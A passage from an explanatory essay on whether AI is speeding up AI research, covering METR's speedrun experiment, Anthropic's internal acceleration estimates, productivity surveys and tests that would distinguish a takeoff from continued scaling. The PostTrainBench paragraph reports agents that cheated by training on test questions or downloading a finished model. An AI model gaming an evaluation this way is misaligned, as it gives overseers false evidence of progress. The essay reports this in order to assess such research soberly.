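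METR defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and people achieve the same improvement. For Opus 4.8 it was $3,300, so the agent achieved more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The figure depends heavily on the human cost, which is uncertain. It would be $120 if people needed only $1,000 for each 1% of improvement, and $14,400 if they needed $10,000.

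METR also asked the speedrun's maintainer to review what the two best models had done. These were some of the larger changes:

| Model | Change | Speed-up | Maintainer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Shorten the schedule and give the last stage a larger share of it | 0.6–0.8% | Accept |
| Opus 4.8 | Have the model look back over less text in the last stage | about 0.6% | Accept, but less general |
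| Opus 4.8 | Continue past the end of the schedule until the error reaches the target | 0.55% | Reject as brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Average recent values of the output weights for the final test | 0.5% | Accept |
| GPT-5.5 | Stop updating part of the network when the error is almost at the target | 0.5% | Reject as brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Load the training text more efficiently | 0.4% | Accept |

The maintainer's favorite change was the faster data loading, which GPT-5.5 found by timing each training step. But he described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would help less with other models. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly combinations of the same few settings. The changes he rejected fit the exact target error too closely to be of much use in ordinary training.

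The agents also relied much more on compute than people did. The two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, and one of them said that ideas, not compute, were the bottleneck. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. METR thinks this is partly because its software gave the agents constant access to so many chips. But if AI researchers keep working this way, a larger workforce will need more compute for each discovery, and it will be harder for labour to replace compute.

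METR compares the agents' progress to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the apples it can reach, but more time doesn't help it reach higher, and a second agent of the same kind can't reach any higher either. METR had found a similar pattern in an older set of AI research tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts, but with 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

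The experiment was harder for METR's agents because record 78 already included improvements that other AI agents had found, which left fewer easy ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* notes that METR did not test newer models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, or measure what people and AI can do together. People and AI agents share the credit for four earlier records, in which the gains were real but the ideas fairly shallow. One of those agents, Station, noticed that the software had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR adds that these records don't look very different from recent human ones, and that four are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas.

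### Why faster code is a weaker test

Anthropic reports much larger gains on a task that sounds similar. Its *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which the company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

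Comparing the models is informative because they all had the same task. But Anthropic warns against reading 52× as a real-world training speed-up, since the result depends on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement. In METR's experiment, for example, Opus 4.8 gained only 1.5% on the speedrun, where people had already made training about 31 times faster.

Making existing code run much faster is weaker evidence for a takeoff than inventing a new method. In the example with one weight, training with a step size of 0.1 takes 36 steps to get within 0.001 of the answer. Running the code 52 times faster doesn't change the number of steps, but raising the step size to 0.5 reduces it to one.

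Faster code is also easier to check than a new method. A test can show within minutes whether it gives the same result as the old code in less time. A new training method is supposed to give a different result, so researchers have to train models to see whether the result is better, and then train larger ones to see whether it stays better. An AI system can therefore become superhuman at speeding up code without making much progress on new methods. It would still help research, because a company could run more experiments on the same chips, but only where there is slow code left to speed up.

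Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, gives an agent more freedom. The agent edits the script that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the change if the error falls. Karpathy reported that an agent found about 20 useful changes in about two days, and that they cut the training time of a model with twice as many layers by about 11%. This is better evidence than Anthropic's task because the agent could change how the model learned, and its changes also worked on a larger model. But many of the changes adjusted settings that Karpathy had left poorly tuned.

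Backlist's *NanoGPT-Bench* summarises a harder test, in which Autoresearch and two general coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, worked on an AI research task that had taken people months. The agents mostly tuned settings and recovered 9.3% of the progress people had made.

PostTrainBench, also from March 2026, covers post-training instead. It gives an agent a small base model, one graphics chip and ten hours to raise the model's score on a benchmark. The agents improved the models considerably, but their versions generally scored well below those that the developers had post-trained for general use. On a few narrow skills, the agents' versions scored higher. Some agents cheated, for example by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model instead of training one. A takeoff would need reliable ways to catch such cheating, because a loop that builds on false improvements soon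 stops improving.

### Open research problems

In all of these tests, the agents had a score to improve from the start. Much of research has no such score, and people first have to decide what would count as progress. Anthropic went part of the way towards testing this in April 2026. It gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supervise it. The score was the share of a gap that the strong model closed:

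share = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor).

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, closing half the gap would mean scoring 70%.

Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other. Their 800 hours were perhaps ten times what two people work in a week, so the comparison doesn't show that an agent gets more done per hour than a person. But a company can run many agents at once, and $18,000 is little for a research result.

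This is the best result here for agents inventing training methods, but its serious weakness is that the method did not transfer cleanly to the large models Anthropic uses in its products. Humans also chose the problem and the scoring. An agent that can test ideas thousands of times against one score on small models may find methods that work only on those models, as happened with early learned optimizers. For a takeoff, the methods would have to work on the successors the agents are trying to build.

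In another test, experts instead of a program judged the work. Chan and colleagues cite as an early proof of concept an automated system that came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper. The paper passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops usually accept more tentative work than the main conference.

Anthropic has also tested how well its models choose the next step in research. It took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had chosen an unhelpful direction, and asked a model to suggest a next step after showing it only what had happened up to then. Another model, which knew how the session had turned out, judged whether the person's or the model's next step was better. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, compared with 51% for a model from five months earlier. But in a separate set of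 127 moments when the person had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. A model could therefore help researchers avoid some mistakes well before it could replace good researchers' judgement.

Anthropic argues that this may matter less than it seems. Ideas as large as the transformer come years apart, and in between, most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. The speedrun partly supports this. Training became 31 times faster overall. Shallow and moderately difficult ideas made it about 21 times faster, and deeper ideas contributed only the remaining factor of about 1.5.

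But many of the shallow ideas were easy only because someone else had already done the hard research. Most of the early records used techniques from published work, and METR estimates that each 1% of improvement took about eight times as much work to invent as to copy. Gundlach and colleagues likewise traced most of the efficiency gain since 2012 to the transformer and the corrected balance between model size and data. Agents that are good at applying and tuning known ideas could speed up progress until the good ones run out. To sustain an acceleration after that, they would have to find new ideas comparable to Muon much faster than people do.

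## Is AI already speeding up AI development?

The agents in those tests worked alone, mostly on small models, and most had a single score to improve. Researchers at AI companies instead hand pieces of their work to many agents at once, check the results and decide what to try next. AI could therefore speed up their research well before it can do much of that research unaided. Outsiders have trouble telling whether this has happened, because the companies hold nearly all the evidence.

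METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on an unusual amount of that evidence. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list of the internal data it saw, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency in pre-training and reinforcement learning, training compute in each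 area, staff numbers, surveys and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

Anthropic also had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints the explanation from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The missing evidence might not have settled the question, since researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of it.

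METR took no payment from Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations, and that AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens to run them. METR mostly used the tokens from Anthropic to analyse the data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also depends on companies for access, and it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

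### How much faster?

METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart and put the new trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year.

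That interval reflects the scatter of the scores under one method of analysis. When METR varied the method, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, though 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that almost every version gave about 2.

The result also depends on unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7× with Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. thezvi concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single step up and the pace otherwise stayed the same.

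A one-time jump can easily look like a faster trend. Suppose a score normally rises by 15 points a year, and one unusually large model adds another 7 points at once. The score then rises by 22 points that year, which looks like an acceleration of about 1.5×. Measured over two years, the score rises by 37 points instead of 30, and the apparent acceleration falls to about 1.2×.

Ord thinks something like this happened with Mythos, because its training run was much bigger than those of earlier models. After allowing for a jump, he estimates an acceleration of about 1.4×. METR found that training compute had not been growing faster than before, but this is consistent with Ord's view, because compute can increase in large steps while its average growth rate stays the same. However, the internal models kept improving quickly after Mythos, so dprkay accepts that a jump alone doesn't fit the scores,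 and finds that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep fits them well.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9× (1.5× to 2.8×) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4× |
| Anthropic's estimate with Haiku 5.5 | 1.7× |
| Ord, allowing for a jump at Mythos | 1.4× |
| dprkay, allowing for a jump at Mythos | 1.63× |

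METR's figure is lower when it includes all developers' models, and METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is only catching up. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, in which case the comparison understates its progress. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result, but his analysis of public data convinced him of it.

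The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the benchmark scores were just the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic left in, and not the main reason for its conclusion. He may well be right, but outsiders can't check. The public evidence makes some acceleration likely, but its size is uncertain. METR itself would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3× or 3×.

AECI also covers only tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers, so other abilities may have improved more slowly. It can also understate progress. Scores on mathematics benchmarks haven't started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

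### How much of it is due to AI?

METR guesses that about 80% of the present acceleration is due to AI, though it calls this guess substantially uncertain. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have helped start the acceleration, but METR doubts they could have sustained it for a year. Over the same period, Anthropic's researchers relied on AI more and more.

The timing only partly supports AI as the cause. The trend changes in October 2025, about when Claude became good enough to write code on its own for hours at a time. But a new model takes months to build, so better coding tools in October could have done little for models that were nearly finished. METR also thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

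So far, AI has mostly assisted human researchers. One researcher told METR that Anthropic had found very promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers described "signs of life". This fits Christiano's expectation that AI would speed up research well before it could run research itself.

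Even so, doubling the pace of AI progress is a lot to expect from AI assistance. METR warns that a marked acceleration would be surprising, in a text that uncutnews reprinted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Improvements get harder to find, and much of AI progress comes from growing compute, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably for the overall pace to double.

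A rough calculation shows how much they would have to grow. Suppose Anthropic's training compute grew 5× a year throughout, like that of the frontier as a whole, and its algorithmic efficiency used to grow 3× a year. Effective compute then grew 15× a year. Twice that pace means two years' growth in one, or 15 × 15 = 225×. Compute still supplies 5×, so efficiency has to supply 45×, and

ln 45 ÷ ln 3 = 3.5.

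Software would have to improve 3.5 times as fast as before. In Greenblatt's formula, software progress rises with labour to the power 0.55. If research compute stayed on its old trend, researchers would have to get nearly ten times as much done. The requirement is lower if efficiency was already growing faster, or if the acceleration is smaller:

| Overall acceleration | Earlier efficiency growth per year | Software improves | Researchers get done |
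|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 3× | 2.0× as fast | 3.5× as much |
| 1.4× | 10× | 1.7× as fast | 2.6× as much |
| 2× | 3× | 3.5× as fast | 9.6× as much |
| 2× | 10× | 2.7× as fast | 6.1× as much |

An increase of six to ten times would be far more than most outsiders had thought possible in 2026. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and after METR's assessment he said he had been seriously wrong. But the gap between these figures is also a reason to suspect that something besides AI assistance contributed, or that AECI overstates the acceleration.

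### More experiments as well as faster researchers

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, a reply to METR published on 28 November, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's explanation of the acceleration leaves out research compute. METR had ruled out faster growth only in training compute. If AI lets researchers come up with ideas and write code faster, they need more compute to test those ideas, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to increase its research compute in proportion. Once Tadepalli accounts for research compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

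He uses Greenblatt's formula, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Applied to the case above, in which software has to improve 3.5 times as fast, it shows why the share falls. If labour and research compute both rise to 3.5 times their old trend, software progress does too, and the overall pace doubles. If only one of them rises, the effect is much smaller:

| What rises 3.5× | Software improves | Overall pace |
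|---|---|---|
| Labour only | 2.0× as fast | 1.4× |
| Research compute only | 1.7× as fast | 1.3× |
| Both | 3.5× as fast | 2.0× |

AI assistance without extra research compute raises the pace from 1 to 1.4, which is 40% of the full acceleration and agrees with Tadepalli's "below half". But extra compute without AI assistance raises the pace only to 1.3, so removing AI would eliminate 70% of the acceleration. The two percentages add up to more than 100 because labour and compute make each other more useful. METR's 80% and Tadepalli's figure may therefore be closer than they look, if METR was estimating how much acceleration would be lost without AI.

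Tadepalli's comparison is the relevant one for a software-driven takeoff, because the stock of chips would stay roughly constant and Anthropic could get the labour but not the extra experiments. Tadepalli adds that his result doesn't depend on this particular formula. He seems to be right, because with equal weights for labour and compute, the share from labour alone is about 22% at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and about 42% at an elasticity of 2.

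His argument is weaker on how much compute Anthropic bought, because an incentive to buy compute doesn't establish the amount. Anthropic certainly had the money to buy more. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* put its revenue growth at about 10× a year. METR saw internal figures that could help settle this, but its public report leaves out the details.

METR also saw no sign that algorithms, training compute, research compute or data would become a serious bottleneck within 12 months, although its view changed several times and it isn't confident. But if Anthropic has been adding research compute as fast as AI has made its researchers more productive, a shortage of compute for experiments would not have appeared yet. It could still appear as soon as the supply of chips stopped growing.

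### Code, agents and long tasks

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. It also reports that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Code is only part of research, so in September Anthropic added an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from almost nothing at the start of the year, and that more than 30,000 agents were working at any one time. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that Claude leads a task if it can do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. On more than 90% of the work, Claude did at least large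 parts under close direction. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

These shares describe who does the work, which may still go only slightly faster. If AI doesn't speed up a tenth of the work, it must make the other nine tenths go almost five times as fast for researchers to get 3.5 times as much done, and 13.5 times as fast for them to get six times as much done. The gap between 90% and 26% also matters, because a person who directs agents closely can direct only a few at once.

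Progress looks less dramatic in OpenAI's data on real research tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's figures for the length of task, measured in human working time, that its AI completes 80% of the time. Between June and October 2026, this length grew much more slowly on OpenAI's internal research than benchmark-based forecasts implied. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks using only tasks that a program can grade, which excludes much of the messy work that researchers do.

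Naam's evidence is compatible with METR's, since OpenAI and Anthropic are different companies and Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic. AI that fails at long projects can also still save researchers a lot of time on short tasks. But his evidence makes it less likely that a doubling on AECI means a doubling in everything AI can do, and it suggests that people will have to manage long research projects for some time. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning by March 2028.

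### Why reported gains exceed measured ones

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than any of these measures show. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had estimated about half that. METR called the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person isn't a gain for the whole company.

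METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's surveys in May, in its review of the company's February risk report. The survey in that report had a small sample, coarse answer options and a framing that could affect the replies, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR added that its earlier research showed how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

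In a randomised trial in 2025, sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a randomly chosen share of the tasks. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial used models that are now long out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions newer data on how AI speeds up software developers. METR thought developers were probably faster with AI by then, but many no longer wanted to work without it and held back tasks from the experiment, which made the size of the gain hard to measure.

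People can overstate the gain from AI even when they estimate the time correctly. Suppose AI lets a researcher make 12 charts in an hour, when each used to take an hour. She would be right that the same work would have taken 12 hours without AI, but she would have made only the two charts she needed most. If the other ten told her little, AI let her do about two hours of useful work in one, so the gain was closer to 2× than to 12×.

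Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter meaning for such productivity claims. A fourfold uplift would mean that Anthropic would do just as well without AI if its technical staff did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt, who wrote the piece in April, thought it very unlikely that AI was helping that much.

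The amount of code has a similar problem. METR researcher Thomas Kwa asked in a July note (METR, 2026) how much more research Anthropic gets from eight times as much code. If each piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, and researchers used to spend half their time writing it, even instant coding could only double their output, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. The amount of code would also only double. Since it rose eightfold, Anthropic must be using more code for each piece of research, and some of that code may add little, possibly because researchers write it for fun.

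More code can still replace some of the other work. Researchers can try several versions of an experiment instead of thinking at length about which one to run. Suppose research output is proportional to code^0.5 × other work^0.5. Eight times the code then gives 8^0.5, or 2.8, times the research. By Greenblatt's formula, software progress is then 2.8^0.55, or 1.8, times as fast. With training compute still growing 5× a year, overall progress is about 1.3 times as fast if efficiency used to grow 3× a year, and about 1.5 times as fast if it used to grow 10×.

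An eightfold increase in code is therefore compatible with an acceleration near the bottom of METR's range. The formulas are simple and the shares are guesses, but the gain would shrink at each step in any company, because code is only part of research labour, labour is only part of what research needs, and better software is only part of AI progress. Kwa guesses that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of research and development, not counting any growth in compute. He notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

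### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to be monitoring all of its internal AI development and to have made its models much harder to steal. The company therefore has a reason to care whether the acceleration is slightly below or slightly above 2×.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below 2×. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2×. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speed-up could plausibly have passed 2×. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97× from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have told readers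 more than "less than 2".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and that the public report understated the acceleration.

Anthropic's later estimates did not rise steadily. In September, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5× in the system card (the document that describes a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 5.5. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7×, and METR's analysis with newer models gave 1.9×. Because METR's confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, AECI could not show whether Anthropic's speed-up was above or below 2×. Part of the change in the estimates from August to November came from new models and different measures,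 not from an observed jump in the pace of research.

McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy. According to 80,000 Hours, the company then stated in its IPO filing that it had crossed the policy's threshold. It based this on the current pace of progress and what it expected from its next models, and wrote that it was still evaluating the implications.

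## What evidence would tell a takeoff from continued scaling?

If Anthropic has doubled its pace, it could be at the start of a takeoff, or coding agents and extra compute could have given it a one-time boost. So far, the two would look much the same. On the takeoff view, AI researchers will make software improve faster and faster, even on a fixed stock of chips. On the scaling view, progress will keep following the growth of compute and data, and AI researchers will help only as far as the chips allow. Some future results would fit one view much better than the other:

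| What to watch | Against the takeoff view | Against the scaling view | Fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress after compute growth slows | It slows too, and stays slow even though AI does nearly all the research | It returns to its old pace through better software alone | It slows for the first year or so |
| Efficiency gains in small models | New methods help only models trained with more compute than before | AI researchers keep finding large gains in small models, and these hold in large ones | A method helps small models a little and large ones a lot, as the transformer did |
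| Time per doubling of algorithmic efficiency | It stays the same or grows after AI takes over the research | It shrinks several times in a row while compute grows no faster than before | It shrinks once or twice |
| Methods that AI invents | AI does most of the research for years, but people still invent every important method | Rival companies adopt more and more important methods that AI invented | AI tunes settings and speeds up code |
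| Companies with little compute | Nearly all new methods come from companies with the most compute for experiments | One of them reaches a new level of ability first | They match the leaders' earlier models a few months later |

A slowdown in chips would be the clearest test, and it may happen without anyone planning it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But the result would take time to interpret. Suppose training compute has been growing 5× a year and efficiency 3×, and compute stops growing just as AI takes over all the research. Progress would then drop to 41% of its old pace on either view. In the accelerating loop described earlier (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01), it would take about 17 months to recover. On the scaling view, it would stay at 41%, or fall further if new methods need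 more compute to be useful.

If rivals adopt an AI-invented method, that is good evidence that it works, because they risk their own training runs on it. But rivals can't adopt a method that its owner keeps secret, so a lack of visible examples is weak evidence that no such methods exist.

Comparisons between companies are weaker evidence. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute. However, OpenAI had already shown what was possible. If companies with little compute fell behind, that wouldn't refute the takeoff view, because a company with more chips can also run more AI researchers.

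Several widely watched signs fit either a takeoff or continued scaling. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* predicts that each further task will cost more to solve as scaling gets expensive, but a feedback loop can accelerate despite rising difficulty. The price of renting chips rose 30% in four months in early 2026, after years of falling by about 30% a year. Todd suggests that this could be an early sign of AI workers becoming more valuable, or just a blip caused by the popularity of coding agents. He also notes that many people expect the length of tasks AI can complete to eventually grow faster than exponentially. This could happen without a feedback loop, since an AI that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks may be able to do so over several months. Because these signs are ambiguous, the table uses algorithmic efficiency instead.

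### Experiments on research itself

These results could take years to arrive. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each achieves. Companies normally give the most compute to the people and projects they expect most from, so it is hard to separate the effect of compute from the effect of talent in ordinary records.

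That experiment would vary compute but not labour. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of both, though they acknowledge that this would be expensive. A company could save money by varying AI labour instead of human labour. It could spend even less by asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The managers would have to be implausibly precise. In the earlier formula for combining labour and compute, with equal weights, doubling labour multiplies progress by 1.33 if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and by 1.46 if it is 2. Hardly anyone could tell these apart, yet only the lower elasticity caps the total speed-up.

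Varying AI labour would be cheaper than varying human labour, and more informative because a company can multiply AI labour by a hundred. That increase would raise progress 2-fold at an elasticity of 0.5 and 30-fold at an elasticity of 2. A small gain could mean that the agents were short of compute or that they were repeating one another's work. The company could find out which by giving the same agents more compute, which would help a lot only if they had been short of it.

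Ho and Whitfill also want to test how well methods found in small training runs work in large ones. Researchers could rank a set of methods using small models and check whether the ranking holds as the models grow. If it usually did, researchers could run many more useful experiments on the same number of chips. But the final check takes as much compute as training a frontier model, so only a few companies could do it.

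They also propose separating the effect of better data from that of better algorithms. Patel and Han have since done this with small models and found that the data contributed more. Ho and Whitfill say such a result could make an explosion less likely, but it would have to hold for large models and for post-training too.

A commenter on the proposal would rather study what stops AI from doing real research, such as its need for huge amounts of data and its inability to keep learning. That would help predict when AI could take over research, but it wouldn't show how much faster research would then go on the same chips, which is what Ho and Whitfill want to find out.

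### Where the research money goes

Companies could also learn a lot from records they already keep. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators of how far AI has automated AI research and what effects this has. They include how researchers spend their time, how often AI takes part in major decisions, what AI is allowed to do without human approval, and how much the compute needed to reach a fixed score falls each year.

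One indicator is the capital share, the percentage of research spending that goes to compute. It should rise as AI takes over work from people, but it also rises when a company pays for a bigger training run. To separate these causes, Chan, Padarath and colleagues would also track how much compute goes to training, experiments and running AI agents inside the company.

Chan, Winter and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring companies to report key indicators. They say that better estimates of r, the returns to research effort, require data on how companies divide their spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. An example shows why the capital share alone isn't enough:

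| Share of research spending | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 20% |
| Training and experiments | 75% | 30% |
| Running AI researchers | 5% | 50% |
| Capital share | 80% | 80% |

Better AI researchers would help Company B much more. If one more ECI point is worth 15% to 30% more AI researchers, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, it adds 0.75% to 1.5% to Company A's research effort and 7.5% to 15% to Company B's. They estimate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining at 15%, so Company B could be close to that threshold while Company A is far below it.

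This calculation assumes that companies spend their money sensibly. A company that could gain more from AI researchers than from experiments should move money from experiments to researchers until an extra dollar brings the same benefit in either. Its spending therefore reflects what it believes each is worth, and that belief may be wrong.

Outsiders can't do the calculation for any company, because companies don't publish what they spend on running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments.

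Even complete data could give little warning. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that many of their indicators measure automation that has already happened, and that a small change can have a large effect. If AI went from doing 95% of the work to doing 99%, the cap on the speed-up would rise from 20× to 100×, but the automation indicator would rise by only four percentage points. The number of researchers might not fall, because people become more valuable while they do the one part that AI can't.

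### Have discoveries sped up?

If AI is making research much faster, discoveries should become more frequent. METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026) looks for this in public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, with January 2026 as the likely turning point. It counts discoveries whether or not anyone credited AI, so it also covers work where AI's help went unmentioned.

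The change is clearest in cybersecurity. These are the numbers of security vulnerabilities disclosed in four sets of software. cURL is a tool for transferring data, and OpenSSL encrypts internet traffic.

| Software | All of 2025 | 2026 so far | Pace compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (to 24 June) | 8× |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (to 5 August) | 11× |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (to 4 August) | 2.8× |
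| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (to 11 August) | 2.5× |

AI or an AI security company is credited with finding 15 of the 36 flaws in cURL, but only 26 of Microsoft's 1,927. Serious flaws generally increased less than minor ones. One database recorded 45% more flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more exploited flaws, though attackers can exploit a flaw long after it is disclosed.

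METR thinks mathematics has probably sped up too, but this is harder to measure. Researchers posted 743 combinatorics papers to the preprint server arXiv in July 2026, up from 377 in January. But the number of papers is a poor measure of discoveries. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that papers did not seem to contain more results, judging by their figures, tables and theorems.

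Lists of open problems are a better measure because mathematicians drew them up in advance. In 2026, AI helped solve two problems and half of another from such lists. The results included a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which the mathematician Stephen Smale put on his list in 1998. METR calls this weak evidence because there are so few cases. Problems from the much longer list of those posed by Paul Erdős are clearly being solved more often, but the dates of the solutions are unreliable, and an earlier increase in 2024 has no good explanation.

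Algorithms matter most for a takeoff, and METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven series tracking algorithmic progress. The series cover the NanoGPT speedrun, a similar speedrun for image recognition, text compression, the chess program Stockfish, two measures of mathematical optimization, and the theoretical limit on how fast computers can multiply large matrices. AI contributed to records only in the two speedruns. Stockfish kept improving at about its usual 50 rating points a year, with one small speed improvement credited to a language model.

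METR was surprised by this because AI had recently set records on several optimization problems at trivial cost. But three of the series could hardly have shown a change in 2026, because the compression record dates from October 2023, the matrix record dates from 2024, and one of the optimization series has one release a year, most recently in 2025. The other four could have shown a change, but they are only weak evidence against a takeoff, since few people may have used AI on them and AI companies have good reasons to keep their own efficiency gains secret.

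METR gives spending as one possible explanation for the difference between fields. Anthropic, for example, promised up to $100 million worth of access to Claude Mythos Preview for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. If the number of discoveries depends mainly on how much compute people use to look for them, the discoveries in cybersecurity support the scaling view as much as the takeoff view.

### Why an acceleration is hard to see early

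Two hypothetical indices of AI ability both gain 15 points in the first year. The steady index keeps gaining 15 points a year, while the accelerating index gains each further 15 points in 76% of the time the previous 15 took, like the accelerating loop described earlier.

| Years | Steady index | Accelerating index | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 1.8 | 26 | 30 | 4 |
| 2.3 | 35 | 45 | 10 |
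| 2.8 | 42 | 60 | 18 |
| 3.1 | 47 | 75 | 28 |

After 1.8 years, the difference is only 4 points, or about three months of progress at the steady pace. A company could produce that by releasing a model three months early. After 2.3 years, the difference is 10 points, which is much harder to dismiss, but by then the accelerating index is rising more than twice as fast as the steady one. About 18 months later, it is rising ten times as fast.

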